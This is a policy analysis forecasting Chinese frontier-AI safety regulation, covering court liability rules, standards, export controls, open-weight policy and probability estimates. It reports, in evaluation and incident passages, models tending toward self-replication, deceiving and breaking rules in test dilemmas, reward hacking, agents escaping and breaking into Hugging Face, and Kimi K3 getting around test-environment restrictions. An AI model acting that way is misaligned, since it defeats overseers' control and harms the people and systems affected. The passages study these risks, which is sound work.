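Courts can impose duties without waiting for regulators. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, its first on the subject according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026), the opinion covers face-swapping, voice cloning, the digital "resurrection" of the dead, algorithmic price discrimination and self-driving car accidents.

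Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under the general rule, a provider of generative AI that exists purely as software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. But the court's official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with its user. The standard is stricter for robots and other AI with a body.

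Under this approach, TC260's guides could acquire some legal weight before any ministry made them compulsory. Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling agent deletes patient records while trying to free up storage. The hospital would have to show that the developer had been careless, and the agent's autonomy would help the hospital's case. A judge would then need some idea of what a careful developer does. The guides could supply one, and a developer that had ignored them would be in a worse position.

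Liability is a poor substitute for a rule against the gravest risks. A lawsuit begins after the damage, the victims of a pandemic could hardly trace it to one model's answers, and no company could pay for the harm. The prospect of liability may still push developers to test agents more carefully, because their ordinary failures are common enough to reach the courts.

### What companies already do

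A regulator writing a frontier rule could copy some of it from developers, as the CAC has often copied from its own earlier rules. One source is the voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies made in 2024 and renewed in 2025, though a working test procedure would be more useful to a regulator than a promise to test.

Zhipu followed something closer to a procedure when it released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting in September 2026. By late October, anyone could download the weights. While outsiders have only limited access, the company can look for dangerous uses and software makers can repair flaws that the model finds. A rule could set a minimum length for this period and the tests a model must pass before the last stage. If the company sets the length itself, it will tend to shorten the period when a competitor is about to release a model.

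Concordia AI's newsletter also reported in October 2026 that Kimi, the model of the Beijing company Moonshot, curbs offensive cyber uses, that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and that DeepSeek was working against reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing its task. The steps on cyber misuse look the easiest to turn into a rule, since the commerce ministry has already named the danger. Another modest start would be requiring developers to publish a frontier risk framework, which sets out what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. California has required this of large developers since its law SB 53 took effect. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that a Chinese law at least as strong would make Beijing's appeals for cooperation more credible, and judges the safety and transparency practices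 of all China's frontier companies to be worse than those of the American developer xAI. The steps reported in autumn 2026 are a reason to check whether that one essay's judgment still holds.

Test results for the models are less encouraging than the announcements. Concordia AI evaluates models independently of their developers through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after the launch of the platform's second version, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The two results come from different versions of the platform and may not be directly comparable. If both are right, models are getting better at refusing dangerous requests, but not fast enough to offset their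 growing capabilities.

Chinese laboratories have found similar weaknesses with other methods. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab gave 21 language models control of simulated computer systems in situations that gave the models a reason to copy themselves, such as someone cutting the resources they ran on. The researchers checked whether each model recognized a need to act, decided to copy itself, succeeded and verified the copy. More than half showed a tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten frontier models in dilemmas where only a harmful act would complete the task, and eight of them misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the misbehavior, but it shifted the models from deception to breaking rules openly and justifying it.

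Scenarios like these are built to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not predict how often it happens in ordinary use. They are still useful to a regulator, because Chinese institutions have already designed the tests and several current models would fall short of a strict pass mark. A ministry that adopted one of these tests would have to choose between a pass mark that domestic developers could already meet and one that would delay their next release.

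## How far can past rules guide a forecast about frontier risks?

China has not yet completed a binding rule on frontier risks, so anyone who forecasts one has to argue by analogy from its rules on chatbots, deepfakes and AI companions. The argument runs like this:

1. China's AI rules have followed a pattern. The CAC publishes a strict draft, other agencies join in, and the final text loosens the duties that companies would find hardest to carry out. Standards and local officials later settle the details.
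2. Similar bodies would make frontier rules, under similar pressures.
3. So frontier rules will probably follow the same pattern.

The pattern describes only what happens to a draft once it exists. A forecaster can't use it to predict whether the CAC will draft a rule on frontier risks, because the record includes only subjects on which the CAC did draft one.

The evidence for a pattern is fairly good, though it comes from six drafts. Outsiders used similar reasoning to predict changes to the companion rules, and Concordia AI also correctly predicted that the agencies would remove duties that were hard to perform at scale. But whether revisions tighten or loosen a rule may depend on the year. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. The algorithm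 rules gained duties and higher fines in 2021, when the economy grew by 8.4 percent and many in the Party thought China had caught up in AI. The generative AI rules lost duties in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that China was still behind. If this cycle explains the revisions, the final version of a frontier rule drafted in a confident year could be stricter than the draft. The cycle gives no clear prediction now, because Chinese AI companies have looked strong since early 2025 while the wider economy has looked weak.

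The claim about similar bodies is only partly true. The commerce and science ministries wrote the export controls, and MIIT led the ethics review measures. TC260 would probably write the tests, but its new AI safety working group has a different sort of leader, Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, according to ChinaTalk. The pressures look more familiar, since officials would again have to choose between control and growth. But a frontier rule would apply to a handful of large developers instead of more than a thousand services, and officials could settle matters privately with each developer.

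### How earlier forecasts turned out

In July 2023, The China Project expected a first draft of the national AI law in late 2024. Sheehan suggested a draft in late 2023 or 2024, followed by 6 to 18 months of revision, which implied a finished text between mid-2024 and mid-2026. Caixin reported on 4 November 2026 that China still had no national AI law. Sheehan had warned that the process had no firm deadlines, but he relied on the State Council's plan and on one precedent, the Cybersecurity Law. Policy then turned toward growth after ChatGPT, which delayed the AI law. A place on a legislative plan is therefore weak evidence of when a law will arrive, and a forecast of frontier duties that depends on the AI law needs a very wide range of dates.

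Two other expectations in Sheehan's essay were more accurate. He thought that ministries could easily reuse the algorithm registry and that regulators would respond to gaps in one rule by issuing another. The companion rules of 2026 fit both expectations.

The Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American research organisation, asked a much narrower question in *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025), which opened on 1 May 2025. A "yes" required a final law, regulation or binding administrative measure that specifically addressed AI development or use and took effect between that day and 31 December. Export controls counted, but drafts did not. If sources disagreed, White & Case's regulatory tracker would be used to resolve the question. RAND's page lists the question as closed and suspended, and gives neither a crowd forecast nor a resolution,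 so it cannot be used to measure forecasting skill.

On a plain reading of the criteria, the answer was yes, because the labelling measures took effect on 1 September. But agencies had issued those measures, with that date in the text, nearly eight weeks before the question opened, so a forecaster could have answered correctly by looking up the date. The question was also broad enough for a rule about labelling pictures to settle it, so a "yes" is useless as evidence about frontier risks.

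Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that the CAC "has not rushed" to issue binding rules since the one on generative AI. This was a judgement about the CAC's pace at the time rather than a dated forecast, and it already fit poorly with the labelling measures, which had taken effect two weeks earlier. Just over three months later the CAC published its draft rule on AI companions, which it finalised the following April. The judgement has held for frontier risks for more than a year. The CAC seems able to move fast when a harm is familiar and the remedy is easy to write, so its general pace is a poor guide to its pace on any one subject.

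Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have also speculated since January 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese developers to stop publishing their models' weights, yet the releases have continued. He compares these observers to American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. Both groups puzzled over why something had not happened when they had little reason to expect it.

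These are only a few forecasts, and nobody collected them systematically. But the successful ones were mostly about how regulators would revise a published text or reuse an old tool, while the failed ones were about whether and when something new would appear. Forecasting frontier rules mostly means predicting new things, which is harder.

### Rarer harms, and danger before release

China's early AI rules dealt mainly with content that the Party feared. An official can judge a chatbot's answer about Taiwan in seconds, but only specialists can judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, and they have no steady flow of public complaints to alert them.

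The CAC has learned technical subjects before. According to Sheehan, when its staff first met companies to discuss algorithm filings, the companies had to use metaphors and simplified language. By 2025 TC260 had numerical pass marks for training data and answers. But regulators learned from many filings by companies that already knew how to filter content. In the May 2026 ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan said that Chinese developers' testing for frontier risks was nowhere near the level of American developers', partly because official compliance work took up their effort. The CAC would therefore have less existing practice to borrow when regulating these risks.

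Officials may also rank frontier risks differently from foreign experts. Sheehan offered what he called a "half-baked" theory that China worries less than the United States about terrorists making biological weapons because it does not see itself as a target of foreign terrorist groups. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, disagreed. He thought the Party plans for catastrophe more than any other regime, and is relatively calm because it doubts how much AI adds to existing capabilities. If Gewirtz is right, one convincing laboratory result could quickly change officials' minds. Under Sheehan's theory, such a result would matter less, and rules on cyberattacks would probably come before rules on biological weapons.

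A second difference is that the CAC's main rules start to apply when a service reaches the public. The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, so a model could escape from a developer's servers before the developer files anything. Ethics review covers some of this gap. The state can also control a laboratory informally. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that authorities in Zhejiang screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, and that some employees surrendered their passports. These controls protect secrets, and officials can guard a model without knowing whether it is dangerous. But they show that officials could intervene in a training run they saw as a security matter without first amending the Interim Measures.

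### Open-weight models

The filing system depends on a provider that controls users' access to the model. The provider can block a request, retrain the model or close the service, and officials can punish it for failing to do so. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy them to a private server, train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and run it unobserved. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) acknowledged in August 2026 that it would not be able to control how people modified GLM-5.3 after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Interim Measures still apply to a company that turns a downloaded model into a public service in China, but they don't reach a criminal group abroad that runs it privately.

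Regulators could act before a company releases a model's weights. Webster is sure that the government can stop a Chinese company from doing so, and so concludes that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. This may give officials too much credit, since they may not have measured the risk at all.

Chinese regulators have reasons to tolerate the publication of model weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. Government offices, banks and the army can run an open-weight model offline on classified data, without a foreign supplier that could cut them off. An engineer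 at Zhipu also told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States has stronger models of its own. That argument is reasonable for a model with trillions of parameters, but it would fail if a much smaller model gained the same abilities.

Webster doubts that political dissent would make Beijing change course, since identity checks and surveillance already make it easy to trace anyone who tries to mobilise people online. He thinks Beijing might do so after a cyber disaster blamed on a Chinese model or a demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen. Even then, officials could continue to allow publication but require developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of training data. Officials may also believe they have time. The usual estimate in Silicon Valley is that the leading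 open Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, so new dangers should appear in the United States first. But a warning would come too late for any dangerous model whose weights are already public, and would come only if the American developer noticed the problem and disclosed it.

Chinese scholars have proposed restricting the release of AI models without banning it entirely. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Basic models would need only a filing, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and developers would generally not publish the most sensitive technology. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone learn how to synthesise the components of a biological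 or chemical weapon.

The October export draft uses tiers too, but it does not sort models mainly by such dangers. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, and ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials can check a parameter count easily, but it is a poor measure of danger. A developer could publish a model with 1.9 trillion parameters that was as good at hacking as one above the threshold, unless the capability criterion caught it. Officials have turned to trade law for a problem that the filing system cannot handle, but they have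 not proposed a general ban on publishing weights, and AI Safety in China summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight".

### Controls without drafts, and the cost of falling behind

Forecasters can compare drafts with final texts only if the drafts are public. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the commerce ministry's closed meetings with developers raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Gewirtz points out that regulators have also stopped Chinese developers from buying some Nvidia chips. Exporters had no chance to comment on the October registration requirement before it took effect.

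Officials could limit frontier models without publishing a rule, because there are few enough developers to contact each one directly. A secret rule on labels would be hard to enforce, since thousands of businesses would need to know what to do. The absence of a draft therefore does not prove that the state has imposed no limits on frontier models. The only visible sign might be an unexplained delay in a release or a sudden change in which weights a company publishes, and even those signs are ambiguous. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed and then published weights for the Qwen 3.8 version, and Webster thinks the first decision was most likely commercial.

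Rivalry with the United States gives China more reason to avoid strict rules, but this was already true in 2023, so the earlier pattern partly reflects it. The effect is also stronger for some strict rules than for others. A rule that delayed a Chinese model by three months would help American competitors, while one that kept Chinese know-how at home might hurt them. The Straits Times carried a report that the state newspaper Global Times had attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Strict controls on what leaves China therefore seem more likely than strict limits on what its developers may train.

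### Do shocks break the pattern?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic let selected companies, including Google and Microsoft, use it to repair their software. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected the first Chinese reactions. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Anthropic had excluded Chinese security companies, even though China's banks, hospitals and energy companies relied on some of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. These people concluded that China needed better defences or a similar model, and they did not ask for limits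 on Chinese developers.

Official reactions were less uniform. By May, Sheehan had heard that some officials regarded Mythos as just another cyber problem, while others seemed shaken. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. But *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen's list of six AI risks still began with the threat to political and ideological security, the Party's oldest concern about AI.

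Incidents with AI agents led to a similar mixture of responses. Early in 2026, the spread of an autonomous agent called OpenClaw prompted several warnings from cybersecurity authorities, and TC260 then proposed its standards for agents. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after American models declined to help. Chinese developers could cite this as an argument for open weights. An incident in August was more awkward for them, because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around restrictions in a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cyber abilities, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, but no binding rule on testing followed.

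So far, shocks have mostly produced warnings, guidance and plans for standards. The October export draft is the main exception. Mythos may have sped up the draft's ban on malicious-code technology, but the draft's list also serves commercial aims, so Mythos can explain only part of it.

Because none of these incidents is known to have done serious damage in China, an older case outside AI is useful. In the crackdown on technology companies that began in November 2020, regulators suspended Ant Group's share offering without waiting for comments on their draft rules for online lenders. According to Sheehan, Xi himself decided to stop the offering after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the government. Authorities later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after its American listing.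 The government also devastated the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

This case departed from the usual order. Top leaders decided first, agencies enforced the decision with powers they already had, and many of the detailed rules came later. Gewirtz expects AI to follow the same course, since regulators of the internet giants also began with censorship and only later confronted wider risks. His comparison is plausible, but the circumstances differ. Ma had challenged the leadership's authority, the economy was recovering strongly, and China was not short of the technology the companies supplied. AI developers, by contrast, are helping the leadership compete with the United States, and Mythos was an American model.

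A disaster inside China that investigators traced to a Chinese model would come closer to the conditions of 2020. The response would depend heavily on whether Xi became personally involved. In 2023 Sheehan saw no sign in the AI rules of the uncompromising style that usually marks Xi's interventions, but Xi has since warned publicly about loss of control. If Xi took charge after such a disaster, the first response would probably be to suspend a model or stop a company from publishing weights, and a softened rule might follow months later.

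### Which parts of the pattern carry over

| Feature of past rules | How well it carries over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of filing and security assessments | Well, for public services | Officials already test these models before launch |
| Softer versions of duties that companies can't perform | Well, once a draft exists | Developers and growth-minded ministries would raise the same objections |
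| Details in standards and local practice | Fairly well | TC260 has the role, but little experience of testing for dangerous abilities |
| A CAC draft that other agencies later co-sign | Partly | Other ministries already lead on exports and research ethics |
| About five months from public draft to final text | Poorly | Security bodies may act in private, and a shock could reverse the order |
| Duties that begin with a public service | Worst | Danger can arise in training or after a developer publishes weights |

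Regulators are likely to soften frontier safety rules too, but the consequences would be different. When the 2023 rules replaced guaranteed accuracy with "effective measures", officials could still see a chatbot's bad answers and tell the company to fix them. A frontier developer under an equally vague duty might run a weak test, find no problems and publish the model's weights. Officials might not discover the mistake until someone had used the model to cause harm.

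## What frontier safety rules does the record lead us to expect?

China is more likely to start testing frontier models through its existing filing system than to issue a binding rule that requires such tests. The chance that tests tied to filing start by the end of 2027 is perhaps one in three, while the chance that a binding rule is in force by then is about one in seventeen. These and the other probabilities below are this report's own illustrative estimates. The report shows the steps behind the main ones so that readers can change the inputs and recalculate.

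### Form and regulator

The first published test for a frontier risk will probably come in a standard or a TC260 technical document (85 percent). TC260 wrote its chatbot tests only after the Interim Measures were issued, because the CAC first had to create a duty to assess these services. That duty now exists, so TC260 could add a test of hacking ability without waiting for a new rule. Sheehan and Singer also find that China's AI policy community is counting on standards and model evaluations, which engineers can revise often and which might make burdensome regulation unnecessary.

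If a binding duty follows, it will most likely come through departmental measures (70 percent). A statute would take longer. Under the legislature's 2026 plan, as quoted by Legal Daily, the bodies concerned are to research and draft AI legislation, but its review depends on circumstances. In November 2026 the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on subjects from Antarctica to cross-border corruption, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It also amended 15 laws in one decision, so a duty for AI developers could be included in a package of amendments. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the government submitted in August, similarly sets up safety rules for self-driving vehicles, People's Daily reported. Zhang Linghan had described this use of amendments the year before.

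Frontier safety rules could also come through a State Council regulation. The CAC is revising the 2000 regulation on internet information services. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) describes a draft that covers AI services and requires security assessments of services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. If the final text extended those assessments to dangerous abilities, the duty would outrank the CAC's own measures. But this is a slow route, since the July draft was the second to go out for comment, according to the CAC notice that 华侨网 reproduced.

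The CAC would probably lead on a first binding rule (70 percent), because it runs the filing system and has the most practice at writing AI rules. MIIT is its main rival. On 6 November 2026, the ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with a built-in AI agent. It calls for risk assessments and better testing before these devices may connect to the network, Xinhua reported, and requires experts to review plans for online upgrades before users receive them. These requirements don't concern weapons or escape from control, but MIIT used a notice to add AI checks to an approval it already controlled, and the CAC could do the same with filing.

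### Trigger, scope and duties

A first frontier-risk test would most likely cover cyberattacks (65 percent). The commerce ministry has already named malicious code in its export draft, and evaluators can check fairly cheaply whether a model breaks into a practice system. Testing whether a model really helps someone make a pathogen takes biologists and a secure laboratory. A run of incidents and worrying test results would be more likely to trigger a rule than one disaster.

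The timing is harder to predict. A July 2026 article in Lawfare suggested that neither Beijing nor Washington would be happy once open-weight models became powerful hacking tools that anyone could use. It said this might be only months away, since a joint American and British evaluation had put Kimi K3 roughly level with the American frontier of six months before. Three months later, the commerce ministry's draft left the publication of most weights close to automatic. Officials may be unhappy about the hacking risk and still decide that the benefits of open weights outweigh it.

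A first frontier safety rule would probably apply when a developer opens a public service or publishes weights, and exempt internal research (75 percent likely). The agencies added research exemptions to both the generative AI and the facial recognition rules, and developers would ask for another. The forecast is wrong if the rule covers training runs or models that a company uses only in-house. Drafters might borrow the export list's threshold of 2 trillion parameters to decide which models the rule covers, although it is a poor measure of danger.

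Duties that require a guaranteed result would probably soften after the draft. A developer cannot prove that nobody will get weapons advice out of its model, just as it could not prove in 2023 that all its training data was true. Duties to monitor every modified copy of an open-weight model would probably soften too, as would very short reporting deadlines. Standards also soften. One 2025 standard covers data annotation, the labelling of examples from which a model learns how to answer. Concordia AI found that the specified share of annotations serving safety fell from 30 percent in the draft to 3 percent in the final version, though the final version also sets a minimum of 200 items for each risk. TC260 might likewise keep a minimum for each risk in frontier tests but cut most of the volume.

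Frontier safety rules would probably keep filing, security assessments, record-keeping and the regulator's power to suspend a service, because companies are already subject to them. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, told Legal Daily that China had built a complete set of reusable tools while regulating social media, online games and e-commerce. Regulators have little reason to give up those tools when regulating a more dangerous technology.

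### Will a binding testing duty be in force by the end of 2027?

The question needs exact terms, or a rule on some neighbouring subject could settle it by accident:

*By 31 December 2027, will a binding national instrument be in force in mainland China that requires developers or providers of general-purpose AI models to test for at least one frontier risk before release?*

Statutes, State Council regulations, departmental measures and mandatory national standards count as binding, but notices, recommended standards and drafts do not. The rule must name the risk or refer to a compulsory test that does. The test must measure what the model can do or whether its operators can control it, so a list of forbidden questions is not enough. Release means opening a service to the public or publishing the weights. Export rules count only if they require such a test.

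The answer is "yes" only if a draft appears in time, agencies issue the final rule and bring it into force in time, and the final rule still includes the testing duty.

The first step is a draft, and the latest useful date for one is 30 June 2027. The CAC published seven drafts of AI rules between August 2021 and early December 2026, counting the unfinished one on digital humans. That is about 0.11 a month, or an expected 0.75 drafts in the 6.8 months to the end of June. None of the seven required a test for a frontier risk. Laplace's rule estimates a chance as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2), which keeps a short record from producing a forecast of zero or of certainty. It gives (0 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 0.11 as the chance that the next draft contains such a test. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.11 gives about an 8 percent chance of a draft with such a test by the end of June.

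Recent events support a higher estimate. Xi has warned about loss of control, the state security minister has asked for a risk control system soon, and other ministries now write AI rules as well. But the leadership still wants growth, and the CAC can act through TC260 without a new rule. A chance of 10 percent seems reasonable, within a range of 4 to 20 percent.

The record is more informative about the next stage. The six finished rules took 126, 186, 200, 347, 352 and 663 days from draft to entry into force. The chance of meeting the deadline therefore depends heavily on when the draft comes out:

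| Draft published | Days left in 2027 | Past rules that were fast enough | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 365 | 5 of 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 31 March 2027 | 275 | 3 of 6 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 30 June 2027 | 184 | 1 of 6 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

A draft published at an unknown date before the end of June would on average appear in March, so 0.50 is the natural estimate. It is probably a little high, because all six rules are finished. If the digital human rule is not in force by 3 January 2027, it will have taken more than 275 days and count as a failure, which lowers the estimate to 4/9, or 0.44.

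The testing duty would have a 70 percent chance of surviving revision, with a range of 50 to 85 percent, though this estimate is a judgement. In its favour, security assessments stayed in both the generative AI rules and the companion rules, and only a few large developers would have to run frontier tests. But TC260 cut its one sentence on frontier risks when it turned its 2024 document into a standard, and a reference to loss of control was dropped from the companion rules.

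The product is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.035, or 3.5 percent. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by 30 June 2027 | 0.04 | 1.4% | 0.20 | 7.0% |
| In force by the deadline | 0.25 | 1.8% | 0.75 | 5.3% |
| Testing duty survives | 0.50 | 2.5% | 0.85 | 4.3% |
| All three | | 0.5% | | 12.8% |

The chance of a draft matters most, and it is also the input about which past rules are least informative.

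The sum leaves out two ways the answer could be yes. A draft published after June might still meet the deadline, since the generative AI rules moved fast enough that they would have met it with an August draft. That adds about 1 percentage point. A serious incident could also lead ministries to skip the draft, as the commerce ministry did in October 2026 when it made exporters register immediately. If there is a 5 percent chance of an incident that produces new limits by the end of 2027, and a 30 percent chance that those limits include a binding test in time, this adds 1.5 points. The total is about 6 percent.

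Extending the deadline by a year changes the forecast more than any plausible argument about whether the testing duty survives. If the deadline is 31 December 2028 and drafts count until the middle of that year, the same reasoning gives about 0.28 × 0.75 × 0.70, or 15 percent, before any allowance for shocks. The low figure for 2027 is therefore consistent with expecting China to impose binding rules on its frontier developers eventually.

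### The route through filing

Officials could require frontier tests without issuing new measures, so this possibility needs a separate forecasting question: by 31 December 2027, will officials in at least one province require developers to test public models for a frontier risk as part of filing? A local filing guide or matching accounts from several developers would be enough to resolve it.

TC260 would have to move quickly to supply the test. The national standard on chatbot safety took 17 months from draft to entry into force, and fewer than 13 months remain, so a new standard at that pace would miss the deadline. The technical document that came before the chatbot standard is a better precedent, since TC260 finished it about four months after the preliminary version and developers soon followed it. There is perhaps a 35 percent chance that TC260 publishes some kind of frontier test by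 late 2027 and, if it does, a 60 percent chance that filing offices apply it in time, so the chance of both is 21 percent.

Officials could also add questions about weapons or hacking to their own tests and publish nothing, and a 15 percent chance of this seems fair. If the two ways were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.79 × 0.85), or 33 percent. Because the same officials' worries would drive both, the true figure is somewhat lower, but by this reasoning it is at least 21 percent, the chance of the other way alone.

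This route is over five times as likely as the binding one, but it would achieve less. It would cover models offered to the public as a service in China, but not developers that only publish weights. An office that added the tests without announcing them could drop them the same way if the leadership wanted faster approvals. A few weapons questions in a chatbot test would show whether a model refuses to answer, but not what it could do once someone removed its safeguards.

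### Three paths to the end of 2028

On the gradual path (50 percent), frontier tests enter a standard or the filing procedure by the end of 2028, and a binding rule comes then or later. Developers refine tests they already run, TC260 writes down the tests that most developers can pass, and filing offices start asking for the results. Local rules may help. Ng counted six provincial-level governments with policies on large models or more general AI, some of which cover safety testing, and noted that such policies can preview national ones. *AI立法地方探路*, published in the state magazine Liaowang in October 2026, made a similar point, presenting local AI legislation as exploratory work for more forward-looking rules on AI safety. Early signs would include a TC260 draft with a pass mark for a dangerous ability, a request for red-teaming results in a Beijing or Guangdong filing guide, or a local law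 requiring developers to test before release.

The first binding rule on this path might be called something like "interim measures for the safety management of frontier models". The sketch below is invented and applies the patterns of earlier revisions to frontier safety.

| Subject | Draft for comment | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | CAC | CAC with MIIT, the NDRC, the science and police ministries, and perhaps state security |
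| Scope | Models above a size threshold or with listed abilities, including those in internal use | The same models once the public can use or download them; research exempt |
| Testing | Developer ensures that the model cannot assist cyberattacks or weapons development | Developer tests under national standards and takes effective measures against the risks it finds |
| Who tests | An accredited outside laboratory | The developer, or a body it hires; regulators may check |
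| Filing | Results go to the CAC before release | Unchanged, through the existing filing system |
| Open weights | No publication without approval | Security assessment first, then release in stages |
| Incidents | Report any loss of control within 24 hours | Promptly report significant incidents |
| Emergency measures | Plan, drills and the ability to suspend the service | Unchanged |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Other laws first; small fines where they are silent |

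The drafters would have plenty of text to copy. TC260's Framework 3.0 includes a separate set of guidelines for developing models and algorithms. Sina News reported that the NDRC's spokesman promised in July 2026 to build a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI, and a clause on emergency plans would be an easy way to carry out that promise.

The change from "ensures" to "effective measures" would matter most in the testing row. The final rule's effect on developers would depend on the standard behind it. The softer text could still delay a release if the standard were demanding, but if it only counted refusals, a developer could comply and still publish a dangerous model.

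The shock-driven path (10 percent) starts with serious harm that investigators trace to an AI model, most plausibly a cyberattack on Chinese banks, hospitals or power supplies. The leadership would first use its existing powers, with the CAC or the police suspending services and telling developers to withhold weights. Written rules would follow within weeks or months, perhaps with a short comment period or none, and the first version could be broader than anything in the sketch above. It might cover training and internal use, since officials would want to know what else the companies had on their servers. Officials would relax the rules later, once developers had shown how much the emergency limits hurt their businesses. There may be few early signs, because this path depends on an unexpected event. The clearest would be a Politburo meeting on an AI incident, an order that takes effect the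 day it is published, or several developers withdrawing weights in the same week without explanation.

On the stalled path (40 percent), neither published standards nor filing procedures contain a frontier test by the end of 2028. TC260 would keep publishing a Framework every September, and its new standards would cover leaks, permissions and content. This could happen without anyone deciding against frontier rules. Developers short of chips would argue that they could not tolerate delay, ministries would disagree about who should run the tests, and American companies would keep encountering new dangers first. Concordia AI reported in 2025 that a major state-affiliated think tank already ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Early signs would be a grading standard that sorts systems only by use and number of users, agent standards that omit resistance to shutdown, or a final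 export list that exempts all open weights. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this path from one in which officials had imposed limits in private.

### What others expect

Sheehan and Singer are the most confident that official guidance will become binding. They compare the Safety Governance Framework with the voluntary risk guide from NIST, the American standards institute, and think China is likely to translate its own into "binding technical standards and regulatory tools much faster". They give no date and do not say that frontier risks will be among the first covered. If they are right about speed, the chance of a draft by mid-2027 should be near the top of its range, and that change alone would double the 3.5 percent estimate. The record so far gives some reason for doubt, because labels, content and data are covered by binding rules or standards and frontier risks are not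 yet.

Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to write hard law. That view is close to the stalled path, though the companion rules have since provided evidence against it.

In July 2026, Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that work over the next three to five years should include raising the rules on filing, transparency and security assessment to a higher legal rank when the time is right. This is advice more than a forecast, but it is consistent with a low figure for 2027. In the Chinese text, the rules would rise from the level of departmental rules, so a State Council regulation would be enough, and the revision of the internet regulation could qualify. In the English version, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), they would rise from "administrative regulations", so only a statute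 would be enough.

A general ban on publishing open weights before the end of 2028 seems unlikely (5 percent) outside the shock-driven path. The sketch above assumes an assessment and a staged release, which Chinese developers could survive commercially. On open weights, this forecast differs most from the view that Beijing will restrict publication soon. An article in The Wire China suggested in July 2026 that limits might now be necessary, though it noted that Xi had just urged his audience in Shanghai to encourage open source.

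Forecasting platforms offer little for comparison, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative's broad question came without a crowd estimate. If a platform adopted the two questions above, its forecasts would provide a better check than any single expert's, because forecasters could update them as drafts and standards appeared.

### Signs to watch

The forecasts start from a 6 percent chance of a binding testing requirement by the end of 2027 and a 33 percent chance of a test tied to filing. Some dates below assume that agencies keep to their usual schedule.

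| When | Sign | Effect on the binding estimate | Effect on the filing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | The digital human rule is in force, or is not | Slightly up if it is, slightly down if not | None |
| 31 March 2027 | No draft with a frontier test has appeared | Down to about 4% | Little change |
| Around May 2027 | The legislature's annual plan lists an AI law for a first review | Hardly any for 2027; the 2028 figure rises from 15% to about 20% | None |
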